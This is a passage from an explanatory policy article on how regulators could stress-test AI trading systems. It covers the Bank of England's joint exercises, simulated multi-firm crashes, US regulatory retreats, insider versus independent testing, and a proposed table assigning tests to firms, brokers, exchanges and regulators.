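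Fixing what the exercise found has taken much longer. The exercise led the Bank to consider changes to the gilt repo market, where investors borrow cash against UK government bonds. The authorities published a discussion paper in September 2025. In July 2026, three years after the exercise began, Bailey told the Treasury Committee that the responses had been mixed and that the Bank was still working out how to respond. The finding affected many firms with different interests, so the Bank couldn't resolve it by telling one firm to make a technical repair.

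A second exercise covers private markets, such as lending by investment funds instead of banks. Participation is voluntary and many of the firms are headquartered overseas, but Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank official responsible for financial stability strategy and risk, told MPs that all the major firms had agreed to take part. The Bank obtained new data on their exposures before it applied the shock. According to FPC member Randall Kroszner, the firms benefit too, because the data can show which trades have become crowded.

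### Whether it could work in seconds

The value of several rounds is easy to see with some invented numbers. A piece of bad news lowers a share price by 2%. For every 1% the price has fallen, AI trading systems at several firms together sell 60,000 shares, and every 100,000 shares sold lower the price by another 1%. The organiser of the exercise calculates

fall in the next round = 2% + 0.6 × fall in the last round

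In a test of a single small firm, the fall would stop at 2%, because that firm's sales hardly move the price. In a joint exercise, the first round of answers takes the fall to 3.2% and the second to 3.92%. With more rounds, it would settle at 5%. If the systems sold 110,000 shares for every 1% instead, the multiplier would be 1.1, and each round would add more to the fall than the last, so it would never settle. An organiser who ran only two rounds would see falls of 4.2% and 6.62%, and might not realise this.

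Simulating a fast crash takes many more rounds than people could handle by questionnaire. People also can't reliably say what an LLM trading agent would do. A risk manager can explain how the firm would raise cash over ten days, but the firm has to run the agent to find out how it would respond to a rumour.

The pace of AI development is also a problem for the organiser. Bailey told MPs that the most advanced models last only two or three months before more powerful ones replace them. At that rate, roughly six to eight generations of models would pass in the 17 months between the launch of the first exercise and its final report.

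The central bank could keep the principle and replace the questionnaire with software. Each firm would connect its agent to a simulated exchange while keeping the code and instructions on its own computers. The bank would set the shock, and the agents would trade with one another for an hour. The bank could repeat the run a hundred times in a week, and again when a popular model changed.

That would suit LLM trading agents, which may take minutes to decide. It would work much less well for the fastest AI trading systems, because their results can depend on which order arrives a few millionths of a second earlier, and connections from firms' offices wouldn't reproduce those timing differences. The exchange's own test environment is a better place to test those systems. The original format is still useful for slower problems, such as a two-day supplier outage, when people would have time to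 find out what others were doing and change their plans.

### The international and American positions

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), chaired by Bailey, brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the world's largest economies. On 10 June 2026, it began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI. According to Business Quarter, the 12 practices cover areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. They aren't binding unless national authorities adopt them. Judging by those areas, they deal mainly with how each institution manages its own AI and leave open who should test many firms together.

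A week later, the G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI further, including in finance. The request, which Breeden quotes in her speech, doesn't mention trading tests.

In 2015, the CFTC, a US regulator, proposed Regulation AT, which would have required many automated traders to test their algorithms and keep the source code available for official inspection. Trading firms objected strongly to handing over their source code, which they considered among their most valuable secrets, without a subpoena. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and replaced its prescriptive rules with a short set of principles, under which futures exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic trading. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded the firms they oversee that existing obligations apply when they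 use AI.

The SEC has also backed away from rules aimed at particular technologies. In 2023, it proposed rules on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive software to deal with investors, and it withdrew them in June 2025. The rules concerned the treatment of customers, so they would have done little to prevent a crash, but their withdrawal makes a separate SEC testing regime for AI look unlikely soon.

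Under the American approach, exchanges are the obvious hosts for joint tests because they already have to select members for yearly tests of their backup plans. An exchange could add a simulated crash to the same weekend. The SEC would probably have to require it, though, since an exchange that imposed a demanding test alone might lose members to a rival that didn't.

### Test close to the code, or from outside?

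Firms have a strong argument for testing their own systems. They know which server holds an old function and which supplier has just changed a model, and they can run 299 drills before an outside team is under contract. If a model is used for only three months, an outsider's yearly report may describe a system that no longer exists. If the courts share Bailey's view of liability, firms would have another reason to test thoroughly.

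However, a firm will test most thoroughly for losses it would bear itself. Investors who sold during Citigroup's 2022 accident bore losses that don't appear in the bank's accounts. A firm that weighs the cost of a test against only its own potential losses will test less than would be best for the market as a whole, even if everyone involved is honest and competent.

Outsiders can compare firms on the same scale and ask questions that employees have learned not to ask. They also have less reason to favor a particular answer. In the July hearing, Stephen Blyth, an FPC member and former trader, called the industry's objection to a limit on borrowing in the gilt repo market a "very effective lobbying argument" and admitted that he would have made it himself in his old job. Traders' views on how strict a test should be deserve the same skepticism as that objection.

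An outside tester is less independent when the trading firm chooses and pays it, because a tester that fails too many clients may lose business. The regulator can reduce this pressure by approving a list of testers, receiving the report directly and making firms change tester every few years. An outside team will still miss things that only the programmers know, so it needs the firm's own test results and a few days with the people who built the system.

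### The case for waiting

Authorities that prefer to wait can point out that there is little to test. Only 2% of the firms in the UK survey had agents with broad autonomy, and Robinhood's agentic accounts held about $100 million in July. A compulsory test written now would probably be designed for the wrong models and uses. It would also take skilled people away from cyber defence, which Breeden called her most immediate concern. The FPC wants interventions to be proportionate and doesn't expect them to prevent every disruption.

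This is a good argument against imposing a full regime in 2026, but a weaker one against starting to build it, because AI trading can grow faster than authorities can develop a test. The number of Robinhood customers with agentic accounts more than doubled between early July and late September, while the first SWES took 17 months. If authorities wait until AI trading is large before they start building a test, the first crisis may come before they have any results.

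Another problem with waiting is that nobody knows what proportion of trading comes from AI systems, so authorities can't tell when to stop waiting. They could start by requiring firms to mark orders from AI trading systems, as firms in Europe already do for orders from algorithms, and then publish the AI share each quarter. This would cost far less than a stress test.

### Cost, secrecy and shared mistakes

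Outside tests have a fixed cost, so they take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A $250,000 adversarial test would cost 0.05% of annual revenue for a firm that earns $500 million and 12.5% for one that earns $2 million. Exempting every small firm would be a mistake, because 50 small firms using the same agent can do as much damage as one big firm. It would be cheaper for an exchange or vendor to test the common design once, and for each firm to test only its own limits and connections.

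Sharing a test creates a different danger. Suppose 40 firms have the same hidden fault, and any test has a 10% chance of missing it. If each firm designs its own test and the misses are independent, an average of four firms will remain faulty, with about a one in 200 chance of ten or more. If all 40 use one common test, the average is still four, but there's a one in ten chance that all 40 remain faulty. Because a crash requires many firms to fail together, the common test is much more dangerous.

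Firms also learn to pass tests they know. Kroszner told the Treasury Committee that most banks now get an A in the Bank's stress tests and know how to achieve it. He meant this as good news, and it may be, since banks hold much more capital than they did. But the FPC thought it important for banks to withstand a range of scenarios beyond the one in the test. For AI trading systems, the authorities could keep a small common test for comparing firms, with new headlines and prices each time, and let each firm design the rest of its tests.

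Confidentiality is easier to protect than the fight over Regulation AT suggests, because firms in a joint simulated crash need to share only their orders. Orders can still reveal a strategy, since someone who watched an agent through 300 crashes could work out when it sells. Only the organiser should therefore see who sent each order, and the other firms should see only what they would see in a real market.

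Publication needs similar care. If the results showed that most large firms stop trading after a 5% fall, a hostile trader would know how far to push the price. Lists of firms that passed could also mislead customers into thinking that a firm's agent is a good investment. Combined results are more useful and less risky. According to Benjamin, the Bank has begun publishing more combined data on positions in core UK markets so that firms can prepare better for shocks. For AI trading, it could publish how many of the participating firms used the same model, how far the simulated price fell, and how much of the fall remained when those firms switched to different models.

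Some traders will always be outside the authorities' reach. The large ones may join voluntarily, as private lenders did, because they get information in return. Retail customers who run agents on their laptops won't, so it is more practical to test the brokers that carry their orders. The companies that supply the models are a harder case. Four technology companies were due to enter the UK's regime for critical third parties by July, but the Bank of England reports that the regime would only partly address some of the risks from advanced AI. The regime covers the failure of services that many firms depend on, and a model that works properly but advises everyone to sell may not count as a failure.

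### A proposed division of labour

Under the proposal below, each test goes to whoever has the best access, and someone else is responsible for checking it. No country is known to divide the work this way.

| Test | Who would run it | Who would check it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill of the stop | Trading firm | Internal audit; an independent tester at larger firms | After every relevant change, with one unannounced drill a year |
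| Blocking of customers' agents | Broker | Financial regulator | Every three months |
| Adversarial test | Independent tester, with the firm's staff repeating old attacks in between | Financial regulator, which would receive the full report | Yearly, and after a change of model supplier |
| Behaviour of widely used models | Public AI safety institute | Central bank and regulator, which would supply realistic trading tasks | At each major release |
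| Simulated crash with many firms | Exchange as host, central bank as author of the scenario | Central bank, which would publish combined results | Yearly |

The financial regulator would set deadlines for repairs. It would also order the repairs in every case, because it is the only candidate with both the independence and legal power to do so across most trading firms. A firm that couldn't cancel its orders might have to switch off its AI trading system until it passed a new drill, but one that failed a simulated attack with false headlines might continue with a lower position limit.

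The joint crash simulation should start as a voluntary pilot with perhaps five firms and one exchange. Authorities could announce that it will become compulsory when AI trading systems account for, say, 5% of trading in any large market, or when one supplier's models account for 2%. The exact thresholds matter less than setting them before any firm knows whether it will be above them.
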